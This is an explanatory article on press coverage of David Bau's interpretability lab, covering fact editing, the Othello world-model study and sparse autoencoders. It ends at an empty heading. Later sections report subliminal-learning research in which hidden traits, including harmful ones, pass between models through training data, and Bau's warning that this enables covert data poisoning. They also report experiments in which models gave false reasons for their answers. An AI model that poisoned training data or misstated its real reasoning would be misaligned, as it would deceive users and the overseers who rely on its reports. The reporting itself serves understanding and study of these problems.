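# David Bau and his lab in press coverage of AI interpretability

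## David Bau's lab and the press record on it

David Bau is a computer scientist at Northeastern University in Boston. His lab studies neural networks, the software behind chatbots and image generators. Researchers in its field, interpretability, try to explain how a trained AI model produces its outputs, often by examining the computations inside it. Journalists have quoted Bau since at least 2019, when he was a doctoral student at MIT. They have reported on experiments he took part in, asked him to comment on other people's results, and covered the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service he directs.

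### What a neural network is and why its makers cannot explain it

A neural network is a very large arrangement of very simple calculators, called neurons because brain cells inspired the design. Bau explained the arithmetic to the writer Yascha Mounk in *David Bau on How Artificial Intelligence Works* (2025), an episode of Mounk's podcast *The Good Fight*. Each neuron receives numbers, multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results. It passes on a positive total but might output zero if the total is negative. For example, a neuron with inputs of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and −1 gets a sum of 1 − 3 = −2, so it outputs 0. If the second weight were 1, the sum would be 4, which the neuron would pass to the next layer.

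The weights are parameters that training sets, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model. An activation is a neuron's output for a particular input, and it usually changes when the input does. Interpretability researchers spend much of their time reading activations, and they sometimes overwrite them to see what happens.

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text. Such models have up to hundreds of billions of parameters, according to Scientific American's *How Does ChatGPT Think?* At each step, the model uses all the text so far to assign a probability to each of about 50,000 words, syllables and letters that could come next. Most of today's models use a design called the transformer, whose attention layers let the network draw on earlier text as a sort of short-term memory.

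Training starts from a network that does nothing useful. The training software feeds it a passage, compares its probabilities for the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. Bau told Mounk that a single adjustment might be 1 percent or a tenth of a percent, and that the process can repeat billions of times. The trained network imitates text but is a poor assistant. If a user asks for the capital of Vermont, it may continue with a list of questions about other states' capitals, since books of questions often look like that. Developers therefore train it a second time on example conversations, a step they call fine-tuning.

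Nobody writes down how the model should reach an answer. Engineers choose the layout, the training text and the target, and the training procedure finds weights that meet the target. A good test score does not reveal the model's method either. Bau gave the example of a classifier that separates cats from dogs by the tips of their ears. It does well on ordinary photographs but calls a pointy-eared dog a cat. Developers commonly test a language model on pages they kept out of its training, which can show that the model predicts well but not why. This is why people call these systems black boxes. The outputs are visible, and anyone who has the model can inspect every parameter, but there is no account of what the parameters are for.

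Some researchers respond by building only models simple enough for a person to follow. Bau instead works on post-hoc interpretability, the study of networks that are already trained. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the aim as understanding the computational mechanisms that underlie a network's capabilities. Bau is one of the review's 29 authors.

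In a second interview with Mounk, Bau reduced interpretability to two questions, what a network knows and what it uses. He imagined a woman who asks a model whether it refused her a loan because of her sex. The model says no, but its training has taught it to say no whether or not that is true. To find out whether the model represents her sex at all, researchers can train a probe, a small second model that tries to predict her sex from the first model's activations alone. Bau pointed to work by Yida Chen, with Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas at Harvard, in which probes recovered fairly accurate guesses about a user's age, gender and education. Simpler probes give better evidence that the information is in the model, because a powerful probe might work out the answer on its own.

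Even a good probe cannot establish that the information affected the decision. To test that, researchers change the activations that represent "female" to those for "male", leave the rest of the file unchanged, and check whether the decision changes.

Researchers disagree about how much these methods can reveal. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probing and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Their title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which a dead salmon appeared to react to photographs of people because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering towards practical problems, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic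 Vision for Interpretability*.

Some researchers are optimistic. In 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argued in a 26,000-word post that networks may follow a logic that researchers have misread. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of MIT Technology Review's article on the post, also includes a reply from Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Press coverage of Bau's results therefore describes early findings, made with methods that specialists still debate.

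### From software engineering to the Northeastern lab

According to his curriculum vitae, Bau earned a mathematics degree at Harvard in 1992 and a master's at Cornell, where he wrote the textbook *Numerical Linear Algebra* with his adviser, Lloyd N. Trefethen. He worked at Microsoft from 1993 to 2000, partly on Internet Explorer, and then at Crossgain and BEA Systems. In 2004 he joined Google, where he created the messaging service Google Talk and later led teams on image search. He began a doctorate at MIT in 2015, after more than twenty years as an engineer.

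His adviser there was Antonio Torralba, and his thesis was called *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*. The word "dissection" comes from an early project. In *Network Dissection* (2017), a post on his website, Bau reported that individual units in vision networks matched concepts people recognise much better than random mixtures of units did. He took this as a hint that networks may break problems down in ways a human could follow, and called it the first step of a longer programme.

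The press took an interest when the MIT group began studying generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which one network makes images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. MIT Technology Review's *A neural network can learn to organize the world it sees* (2019) described how the researchers switched groups of neurons on and off and found some that drew trees and others that drew doors. Their app, GANpaint, let anyone paint this way. MIT News' *Teaching artificial intelligence to create visuals with more common sense* covered a version that edits a user's own pictures. MIT News' *Visualizing an AI model's blind spots* reported a weakness in GANs that redrew photographs. They tended to leave out people, cars and signs, and in one case removed a pair of newlyweds from the steps of a church.

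Bau finished his doctorate in 2021 and spent a year as a postdoctoral fellow in Martin Wattenberg's lab at Harvard. In 2022 he became an assistant professor at Northeastern and started his own lab there. Since 2024 he has directed NDIF, which has $9 million in funding from the US National Science Foundation. His CV lists eleven doctoral students. His former postdocs include Aaron Mueller, now a professor at Boston University, and Sam Marks, now at the AI company Anthropic.

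### Who wrote the two best-known papers

Two pieces of work repeatedly appear alongside Bau's name, and he is not the first author of either. In this field, the first author usually did most of the hands-on work, and the last author is usually a senior researcher who oversaw it.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME, a method for changing one fact in a language model. Its first author is Kevin Meng of MIT, whom Bau's CV lists among the undergraduates he supervised, followed by Bau, Alex Andonian and Yonatan Belinkov. Bau's lab website puts an asterisk beside Meng's and Bau's names, which commonly indicates equal contribution. It is therefore fair to call ROME Bau's work if Meng gets at least equal credit.

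The Othello paper, *Emergent World Representations* (2023), reported that a model trained only on sequences of moves had formed an internal picture of the board. Kenneth Li, a Harvard student, is first author, Bau is third of six, and Wattenberg, the head of Bau's old Harvard lab, is last. That makes it a collaboration Bau joined, and "Bau's lab found" would overstate his part.

Reporters have credited the researchers unevenly. The main press account of both papers is a Nature feature by the science writer Matthew Hutson, *How does ChatGPT 'think'?* (2024), which Scientific American later reprinted. Hutson names Li for the Othello work, "working with Bau, Wattenberg, and others", but credits the fact-editing work to "Bau and his colleagues". Meng's name appears only in Nature's reference list, in the entry for a 2023 follow-up paper on editing many facts at once, not the paper that introduced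 ROME. The lab's website names both Meng and Li in its summary of the feature.

Attribution is even less precise in conversation. In their second interview, Mounk recalled the best-known ROME example, in which a model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and suggested that the work was Bau's. Bau agreed and went straight on to the science. A reader who knew the work only from the press could easily mistake a student's paper for the professor's, though none of this is an error of substance.

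### What different kinds of coverage can show

Hutson's feature is the most informative single article because he wrote it for a journal with no stake in the lab and asked someone outside the lab about its work. Peter Hase, a computer scientist at Anthropic, told him that one of the lab's methods was informative but incomplete. Independent reporting like this shows that outside editors found the research worth explaining to a wide readership, and sometimes shows what other specialists think of it. It cannot show that the results are correct, which requires examining the papers and trying to repeat the results.

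Press coverage of the lab also varies in how independent it is. MIT owns MIT Technology Review, and the magazine's 2019 article on the GAN work quoted only Bau and Hendrik Strobelt of IBM, both members of the team. MIT's press office, by contrast, quoted an outside researcher that July, Jaakko Lehtinen of Aalto University in Finland, who praised the work highly.

Other stories quote Bau briefly on other people's research. Northeastern Global News' *David Bau in the Press* reproduces one such remark from NBC News, about a study which found that AI models can pick up bad behaviour from each other. Bau said this could help people who want to plant harmful traits in a model through its training data. The quotation is evidence of Bau's standing, because a reporter chose him to comment on the finding, but not of the quality of his lab's experiments.

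The same Northeastern page lists Oliver Whang's New York Times Magazine article "We Don't Really Know How A.I. Works. That's a Problem." and quotes a hopeful line from Bau in it. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), a technology blogger, summarised the article at length without mentioning Bau, so the university's list may include articles that discuss him only in passing.

The two conversations with Mounk are the fullest record of how Bau explains the field at length. Mounk invited Bau after meeting him at a Harvard workshop because he felt that nobody had explained the technology to him more clearly. But Mounk asks questions as a layman who wants to learn, and no other specialist is present to object, so the interviews document Bau's views well but do little to show that those views are right. The published transcripts are also condensed, and only paying subscribers can access the last part of the first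 conversation.

Finally, universities and funders announce their own successes. Their notices are reliable for names, dates and sums of money, but their praise calls for some caution. The same material can also appear in several outlets. In July 2019 MIT News quoted Bau comparing AI systems to old television sets that people fix by hitting them on the side, and VentureBeat's *GAN Paint Studio uses AI to add, delete, and modify objects* carried the same quotation. A count of articles would include both, though the words came from one interview, or perhaps one press officer's email.

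The lab's website lists three items under "In the News": a January 2025 article by Abi Olvera in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hutson's Nature feature, and Northeastern's own announcement of NDIF. The Northeastern page also lists three items, from *The Good Fight*, the Times Magazine and NBC News. No item is on both lists, and neither list includes the 2019 coverage from MIT, so counting items would be an unreliable way to measure press coverage. Northeastern's list is plainly selective, and it omits the Nature feature, which includes Hase's reservation. The coverage discussed in the following sections is also a selection, limited to items that a reader can trace to an outlet and, in most cases, to a named writer. It can show how particular journalists and institutions saw Bau and his lab, but not how often the press has written about him.

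## How the press reported the lab's experiments on facts and world models

Matthew Hutson's feature appeared in Nature on 14 May 2024, and Nature Podcast's *Audio long read* ran a spoken version. Hutson covers the whole field, from asking chatbots to explain themselves to examining their neurons, so each of Bau's projects gets only a few sentences. These are mostly accurate, but where they depart from the papers, they tend to make the experiment sound simpler or the result broader than it was.

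### Tracing a fact through the network

ROME began with causal tracing, a way to test which activations matter for an answer. Hutson explains it with the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which a model completes with "basketball". The researchers replace the name with "blah blah blah" and get a different answer. They then restore activations from the original prompt until "basketball" returns.

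The procedure that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, describe is a little different. Their example is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should lead to "Seattle". A transformer turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers and updates that list at every layer. Each update combines the output of attention with that of a small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each token separately. The researchers call the list for one token at one layer a hidden state, and they ran the model three times:

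1. In the clean run, they entered the prompt and saved every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the numbers for "The Space Needle" and left the other words alone. The model lost much of its information about the subject, so "Seattle" became less likely.
3. In the restoration run, they used the noisy input again but reset one hidden state to its clean value. The rest of the computation then continued as usual.

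The state's indirect effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the restoration run minus its probability in the corrupted run. For example, if restoring the state raises the probability from 10% to 40%, the indirect effect is 30 percentage points.

The team repeated this on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, completes correctly. The right answer's probability averaged 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% after the noise was added. Restoring states in the last layers at the end of the prompt helped a lot, as expected, since the model is about to produce its answer there. The new finding was a second cluster of important states, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. Restoring a single state there, at layer 15, raised the probability by an average of 8.7 percentage points.

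MLPs seemed to matter more than attention at that token. Restoring their outputs gained up to 6.6 points, against 1.6 for attention. The researchers had to restore ten layers of outputs at a time to see this, because restoring a single MLP's output made almost no difference. There were exceptions to the pattern, such as "Windows Media Player", where the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the end of the name.

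"Blah blah blah" conveys the idea well enough, but noise keeps the number of tokens in the prompt the same, so every state in the corrupted run has an exact counterpart in the clean one. The researchers also measured how much each state changed the probability of the right word, rather than stopping when the word reappeared. This gave them a map of stronger and weaker effects, whereas Hutson's version suggests a sharper division between crucial areas and the rest.

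### Changing one fact

Meng and colleagues proposed that the MLPs in the middle layers work like a lookup table. The subject's name goes in as a key, and facts about the subject come out as a value. If so, changing the value one key retrieves should change a fact, and ROME does this by altering a single matrix in one MLP.

Suppose the researchers want the model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris. To get a key, k, they run the name through the model after 50 short random openings and average the activations inside the chosen MLP at the name's last token. They then search for a value, v, that makes "Paris" the likely answer when the MLP outputs v. The search penalizes changes to how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.

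The last step is to write the pair into the matrix W. ROME looks for a new matrix Ŵ that sends k exactly to v and otherwise disturbs the stored pairs as little as possible. If the columns of K are the existing keys and C = KKᵀ, the solution is:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The numerator of Λ is the difference between the desired value and the one W now returns. The added term is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, which makes it a rank-one matrix and gives the method its name. For example, a matrix might send (1, 0) to (2, 0) and (0, 1) to (0, 3), with those two inputs as its only keys. To change the output for (1, 0) to (5, 1), the formula adds (3, 1) to the first column and nothing to the second, so the output for (0, 1) is still (0, 3). Real keys overlap, so an edit usually has some effect on other facts. C⁻¹ limits this by making the change smaller along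 directions that many keys share. The team estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

A good edit should hold when a prompt is reworded and leave other subjects unchanged. To test both requirements, the team built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements for an editing method to install. In tests on 7,500 of them, older methods generally met one requirement and failed the other. After edits by a version of an editor called MEND, tuned for the dataset, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the correct one on 97.0% of reworded prompts. But it gave the correct answer the higher probability for similar subjects only 5.5% of the time, compared with 78.1% before any edit. A restricted form of fine-tuning had the opposite problem, scoring 70.3% on similar subjects but only 48.7% on reworded prompts. ROME was the only method in the comparison that avoided both failures.

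One of the test statements was that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After the ROME edit, GPT-2 XL described Curie as a physician in several contexts and still said that Robert Millikan, another physicist, worked in astronomy. After the MEND edit, it described Millikan as a medical scientist too.

This supports Hutson's statement that the edits were specific and generalised well. The feature doesn't mention a side effect that the researchers themselves report: an edited model makes up further details to fit the new fact. For example, the edited GPT-2 XL also credited Curie with inventing the first vaccine. Someone who wants to correct an outdated fact would need to know this.

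### What Hase's objection leaves standing

In the feature, Peter Hase expressed a reservation about causal tracing. He told Hutson that edits can work even in layers that tracing does not pick out, which researchers had not expected. In the study behind this remark, *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) reached the stronger conclusion that tracing a fact hardly helps in choosing which layer to edit.

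They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. For each fact they measured the tracing effect at different layers, made a ROME edit at each of nine layers, and recorded how much the edit raised the probability of the new answer. If a fact sits where tracing locates it, edits there should work best. At layer 6, the layer usually edited with ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Some layers are better for editing than others, but they are much the same layers whichever fact is being edited.

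The team then tried tasks that should have suited tracing better, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The tracing results explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation. The main result also held on GPT-2 XL and on a second dataset.

The objection does not undermine ROME's success as an editor. Hase and colleagues got an average score of 99% at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer they tried except the last. They also accept that tracing revealed the role of MLPs at the last token of the subject, and that ROME works better there than at other tokens.

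A successful edit does not confirm where a fact is stored. Meng's team had found that edits worked best, on average, in roughly the layers identified by tracing, and took this as evidence that they understood how the model stores facts. Hase's team showed that this agreement disappears for individual facts. Information may build up over many layers, so that an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. The original paper had already suggested that any middle layer could hold any given fact, which fits this explanation fairly well, though the edits also worked outside the middle layers.

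*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applied ROME to a language model with a different design, cites the finding as a reason to test edits across layers. Hutson's paraphrase is correct, but a reader could take it to mean that tracing misses only a few good places to edit, when in fact tracing is almost no help in choosing a layer.

### Whether the edits work outside the original tests

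Hutson also reports the team's view that its methods should be useful for fixing wrong or outdated facts without retraining. Later tests make this look optimistic. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited models to correct their wrong answers, then tested them more as a user would. Across six editing methods, the average success rate on one model was 38.5%, whereas earlier studies had reported about 96%.

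Much of the gap came from how researchers had scored edits. Under a practice called teacher forcing, the test software supplies the correct earlier words of an answer while the model produces the next one, so an early mistake does not affect later words. The software also cut answers off at the length of the correct one, which hid a common fault where an edited model gives the right answer and then keeps going. One model named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics and then kept repeating his name.

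ROME did better than most. Yang and colleagues tested a corrected version of it on Llama-2-7b-chat. Its success rate on their questions fell from 95.5% under the old scoring to 58.5% under theirs. On CounterFact, it fell only from 99.6% to 83.6%. A single ROME edit therefore often works, but much less reliably than it seemed to under the old scoring.

Repeated edits are a more serious problem. After 1,000 successive edits, ROME's success rate was 0.1% on all three models Yang's team tested, and the models had lost most of their ability to answer unrelated questions. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports a collapse on GPT-2 XL after only 25 edits.

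The feature also mentions a process for editing facts in bulk. This is MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each change over several layers. MEMIT stayed stable on GPT-J in the 2026 test, but in Yang's much longer series it failed almost completely when the edits were made one at a time. It did best when all 1,000 were made in one batch, but even then its success rate was below 30%. Hutson could not have known these results in May 2024, and he attributed the claim of usefulness to the researchers. Still, ROME now looks like a good laboratory tool, not a way to keep a chatbot up to date.

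### What Othello-GPT learned

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. To tell which moves are legal, a player needs to know the colour of the discs already on the board.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 entries, one for each square where a player can place a disc, since the four central squares are full from the start. The model received no rules and no picture of the board. One version learned from four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 championship games, and the team kept the rest for testing. Another learned from 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves.

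The version trained on random games chose an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. It could not simply have memorised the games, because when the researchers trained another copy without games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, its error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's activations. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums, were wrong at least 20% of the time. Probes with an extra layer were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time on the random-games model. The same kind of probe was wrong about 25% of the time on a network with random weights, so the probes' success depended on what the model had learned.

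To test whether the model used the board to predict moves, the team adjusted the activations until the probe indicated a different disc on one square, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors per case without the change and 0.12 with it, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because no game in the model's training data led to such a board.

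Hutson reports that the probe found an internal map of the discs in the model, but he leaves out this intervention, so readers don't learn that changing the map changed the moves. The omission is odd, because he describes other researchers' interventions on models' activations elsewhere in the feature.

Some of his wording also makes the experiment sound closer to ChatGPT than it was. He calls Othello-GPT a large language model, but it was small and was not trained on language. He says it learned from "past games", which is true of the championship version but not of the more accurate one. He introduces the result by saying that some researchers think networks build "fleshed-out visions of the 3D reality" behind their training data. Othello-GPT represented a flat board with three possible contents per square, which is a world model in the technical sense but far simpler than a vision of 3D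 reality.

### How far the world model goes

Follow-up work soon changed the paper's conclusion that the representation was essentially nonlinear, which Li's team had drawn because their linear probes failed. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the model tracks whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white, so the labels switch after every move. When they trained linear probes to identify "mine", "yours" and "empty", accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%.

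A simpler probe also worked, which strengthened the case that the model represents the board internally. The finding also made that representation easier to alter. Adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer could flip a disc, and left an average of 0.10 errors. Nanda and colleagues say that their results do not contradict the original study. The results are consistent with its main claim, but they contradict its conclusion that the representation is nonlinear.

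They also found that, late in the game, the legal moves were often readable in an earlier layer than the full board. This suggests that the model does not always work out the board before the moves. It may use shortcuts at that stage, when most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be a legal move.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) report a more sceptical test. They trained their own models on Othello games, then gave them new tasks that depended only on the board. In one task, they gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1, trained the model further on a small sample, and checked its labels for other games. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a model that relies on the board should give those sequences the same label.

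The transformer scored 0.703 out of 1 on this measure. A network with no Othello training scored 0.708, so learning the game had not helped. The trained model was also worse at telling different boards apart, scoring 0.624 against the other network's 0.843. It tended to group boards that allowed the same next moves, which suggests that it had learned little about the board beyond what it needed to predict legal moves.

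Vafa and colleagues found something similar with simulated planets, which are closer to the physical reality Hutson mentioned. A transformer predicted orbits almost perfectly, but when they trained it further to predict gravitational forces, its answers implied a different nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems.

Other researchers read the Othello evidence more favourably. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board. These findings are compatible, because a model can represent the board and use it to predict moves without relying on it for a new task. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) similarly attributes to the original model both a world model and a variety of brittle shortcuts.

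None of the Othello experiments shows that a chatbot forms a picture of the physical world from ordinary text. Li and colleagues did not claim that it does, and left natural language to future work.

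## What Bau tells journalists about AI's opacity

Hutson's Nature feature, which Scientific American reprinted, opens and closes with quotations from Bau and contains most of what he has since told reporters about opacity. He makes four separate claims in it: that the people who build AI do not understand it the way engineers understand ordinary software, that a neural network is much easier to study than a brain, that companies hinder research by keeping their largest models secret, and that somebody has to take responsibility for the research.

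### What the builders do not know

Bau compares current AI with search at Google, his former employer. He told Hutson that if a website drops in the search rankings, someone at Google will have a good idea why. With current AI "there is no such understanding", even among the people who build it, and he said this terrifies him.

Oliver Whang drew a similar contrast in his April 2026 New York Times Magazine article, using Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Deep Blue examined billions of positions, but its designers had written the rules for scoring them. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger quotes, Whang writes that "there was no mystery" about what went on inside such machines.

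Few people in the industry dispute this part of Bau's case. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged in an April 2025 essay that AI developers do not understand how their own creations work.

Bau went further in his first conversation with Mounk, which Mounk's episode index dates to 30 September 2025, by criticising his profession for tolerating the gap in knowledge he had described in 2024. He said that mainstream AI researchers had for many years preferred methods whose internal numbers had a clear meaning, but that neural networks then worked so well that the field grew comfortable with not knowing what the neurons were for. Bau thinks that engineers have a duty to understand what they make, and that universities are now training computer scientists to believe they have no such duty. He called this "a fundamental error". Amodei's admission supports Bau's description of the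 gap, but the criticism is a judgement about what engineers owe the public, and someone who thinks that thorough testing is enough could reasonably reject it.

### Secrecy is a different problem

A model whose weights anyone can download is opaque only in the sense that nobody can explain its workings, even though they are in plain sight. Bau told Hutson that researchers can look at every neuron in a network, run it millions of times and interfere with it as they please, "and we don't have to get a consent form". In his second conversation with Mounk, in June 2026, he estimated that a neuroscientist may need five years to examine a handful of neurons in a mouse. A computer scientist can record billions of signals from a network within minutes, but making sense of so much data is difficult.

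This advantage depends on having the model. In the Nature feature, Bau objects to the secrecy of OpenAI and some other companies about their largest systems. OpenAI told Nature that it keeps this secrecy for safety reasons. Hutson presumes the aim is to stop bad actors from exploiting details of how the models work.

Secrecy and lack of understanding are separate problems. Bau says people inside Google understand its secret ranking system, whereas nobody can fully explain an open-weight model, even though it is public. OpenAI's largest models have both problems. Publishing their weights would solve only the secrecy, though it would let many more people study how the models work. OpenAI's safety argument weighs against public disclosure, but less against letting selected researchers run supervised experiments, which would address much of Bau's complaint. The feature does not include Bau's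 response to the safety argument.

The companies do some of this research themselves. Hutson mentions a 2023 project in which OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain individual neurons in the much older GPT-2. But a company that studies its own models also decides which models to study and what to publish.

The European Union's AI Act requires explanations from "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a school place. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, told Hutson that language models do not count as high-risk and might be exempt from the requirement in most uses. Bau said that this should not excuse their makers, and that someone must be responsible for "either doing the science or enabling the science". NDIF is his own attempt to make the research possible for others.

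### A warning about hidden traits

In 2025, NBC News quoted Bau on a study of "subliminal learning" in *AI models may be accidentally (and secretly) learning each other’s bad behaviors*. Researchers took a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write training data for a "student" model. They removed anything related to the trait from the data, but the student still picked it up. Harmful traits were passed on too, and some student models recommended murder.

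Bau's comment was about deliberate misuse. *AI models can secretly teach each other to misbehave, researchers say* quotes him, via NBC, as saying that the researchers had shown how people could "sneak their own hidden agendas into training data", and that this would be very hard to detect. This is a form of data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model by tampering with its training data. Ordinary defences look for suspicious content, and this data may contain none.

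In the experiments, traits passed only between models with the same base, for instance from one GPT model to another but not from GPT to Qwen, a Chinese family of models. So an attacker would need a teacher model related to the target. Fox News' *AI models can secretly infect each other* reported both Bau's warning and this limit. The study appeared in Nature the following April, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. Bau's warning is still a forecast about what attackers might do, and the experiments did not test a real attack.

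### What happened after Bau's "corner"

Bau's most hopeful press quotation appears in Whang's article. Bau told him that people would agree there was evidence "that the black box is not totally opaque", and added, "I think we've turned a corner." Northeastern Global News' page of press mentions shows only the quotation under the article's headline, so a visitor could take it for Bau's verdict on the field in the spring of 2026.

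In the article, Whang places it after a paper on sparse autoencoders that Anthropic published in late 2023, and before the disappointment that followed. Sparse autoencoders are a tool for dealing with neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's researchers studied a very small language model and found that each of 512 neurons in one part of it behaved this way. They then described the activity of those neurons as combinations of 4,096 patterns, each of which seemed to respond to a single concept.

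The tool is itself a small neural network. It takes a list of activations, x, and turns it into a longer list, f, which records how strongly each pattern is present. It then tries to rebuild x from f. If x̂ is the rebuilt version, training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the patterns' strengths, which can't be negative. Suppose two neurons have activations (3, 4), and the available patterns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Three units of the first plus four of the second rebuild the activations exactly, with a penalty of 7λ. Five units of the third also rebuild them exactly, with a penalty of 5λ. Training favours the description with the smaller penalty, which uses one pattern instead of two. Researchers hope that such a pattern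 corresponds to one idea, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

The results were striking, and others shared Bau's enthusiasm. In the Nature feature, Peter Hase called this line of work exciting and promising, though he had reservations about causal tracing. But Andy Zou of Carnegie Mellon University told Hutson that the approach was less suited to the more sophisticated things AI does. Bau himself was already cautious while hopes were high. When Wired asked him in June 2024 about OpenAI's use of sparse autoencoders on GPT-4, he welcomed the work as progress but said that the method needed to become more reliable.

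Doubts about sparse autoencoders grew. Méloux and colleagues include the tool in their warning about networks with random weights. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin that the tool was overrated. He also no longer expected researchers to reverse-engineer a whole model.

None of this refutes what Bau said. A box that is "not totally opaque" can still be mostly opaque, and the 2023 paper was decent evidence for that limited claim. "We've turned a corner" now looks less justified, at least if he meant this particular method. Readers can see that from Whang's sequence, but Northeastern's page leaves out what came next. The quotation alone also does not show whether Bau was speaking at the time or in hindsight. In June 2026 he was plainly more guarded, and told Mounk that all of this work was preliminary.

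### Whether a chatbot's displayed reasoning is real

Many chatbots now show a running account of their "thinking" before they answer. In the June 2026 conversation, Mounk asked Bau whether that text was a window into the machine or a fake. In a long answer, Bau said most people believe it is "somewhat of a window". The text is worth reading and often revealing, but it is one more output of the network and may differ from the computation that produced the answer.

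The Nature feature described an experiment that shows how far a model's stated reasons can diverge from its actual ones. Sam Bowman of New York University and Anthropic, with colleagues, gave models a series of multiple-choice questions whose answer was always A, then a test question. The models usually chose A again, whether or not it was correct, and almost never gave the pattern as their reason. One model had correctly judged a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney to be plausible. After a series of As, it called the same sentence implausible, saying that "18" probably referred to American football or golf.

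Bau gave Mounk several reasons to expect such gaps. Models learn to write out intermediate steps because doing so helps them reach right answers, and this training rewards a right answer even if the steps don't accurately record how the model reached it. Without intervention, models drift into a mixture of English, Chinese and other languages, so developers train them to keep the text readable. Even then, a model might use ordinary English words to mean something else. Safety training that teaches a model to deny bias, as in Bau's loan example, also affects the displayed reasoning, so reasoning that shows no bias is weak evidence that the decision was unbiased.

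Koyena Pal, one of Bau's doctoral students, tested displayed reasoning by giving one model's reasoning to other models as though it were their own. Reasoning from the stronger models tended to lead the others to similar conclusions, and people found the more effective reasoning easier to follow. Bau called the study preliminary and was careful about what it measures, since an argument can persuade human readers and lead other models to the same conclusion without being the one the first model used.

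Researchers can look beyond a language model's output with a technique called the logit lens. The model's last step converts its final layer of activations into predictions for the next word. The logit lens applies that same step to earlier layers, which shows roughly which word the model would predict if it stopped there. Bau's example is translating *gato*, the Spanish for "cat", into Portuguese, where the word is also *gato*. About halfway through a network of some fifty layers, the lens shows words such as "cat" and "feline" in English, and sometimes "cat" in Chinese, even though the model could simply copy the Spanish word. The model seems to pass through an idea of a cat that belongs to neither Spanish nor Portuguese, and nothing in its output reveals this intermediate step. Like any probe, though, the lens cannot show that the model uses what the lens finds.

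Bau leaves open the possibility that models can sometimes describe themselves accurately. Another of his students, David Atkinson, invented a person with particular tastes in ice cream and trained models on about a hundred of that person's choices. He then asked the models to state the preferences behind those choices, such as how much the person valued chocolate on a scale up to 100. Large models gave reasonable numbers, even though they had seen only examples of the choices. Early results suggest that models can do this when training stores the information in earlier layers, but not when it is stored too close to the final layer. Several labs have also tried to get models to report on their own individual neurons, mostly without success.

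These details give a less alarming picture than the short quotations do. According to the Nature feature, nobody has the kind of understanding Bau had at Google. The interview adds that researchers can answer some narrow questions about some models, and that a model's own account is sometimes accurate. This still offers little comfort to anyone who wants to know whether a particular answer was honest.

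### How much understanding to aim for

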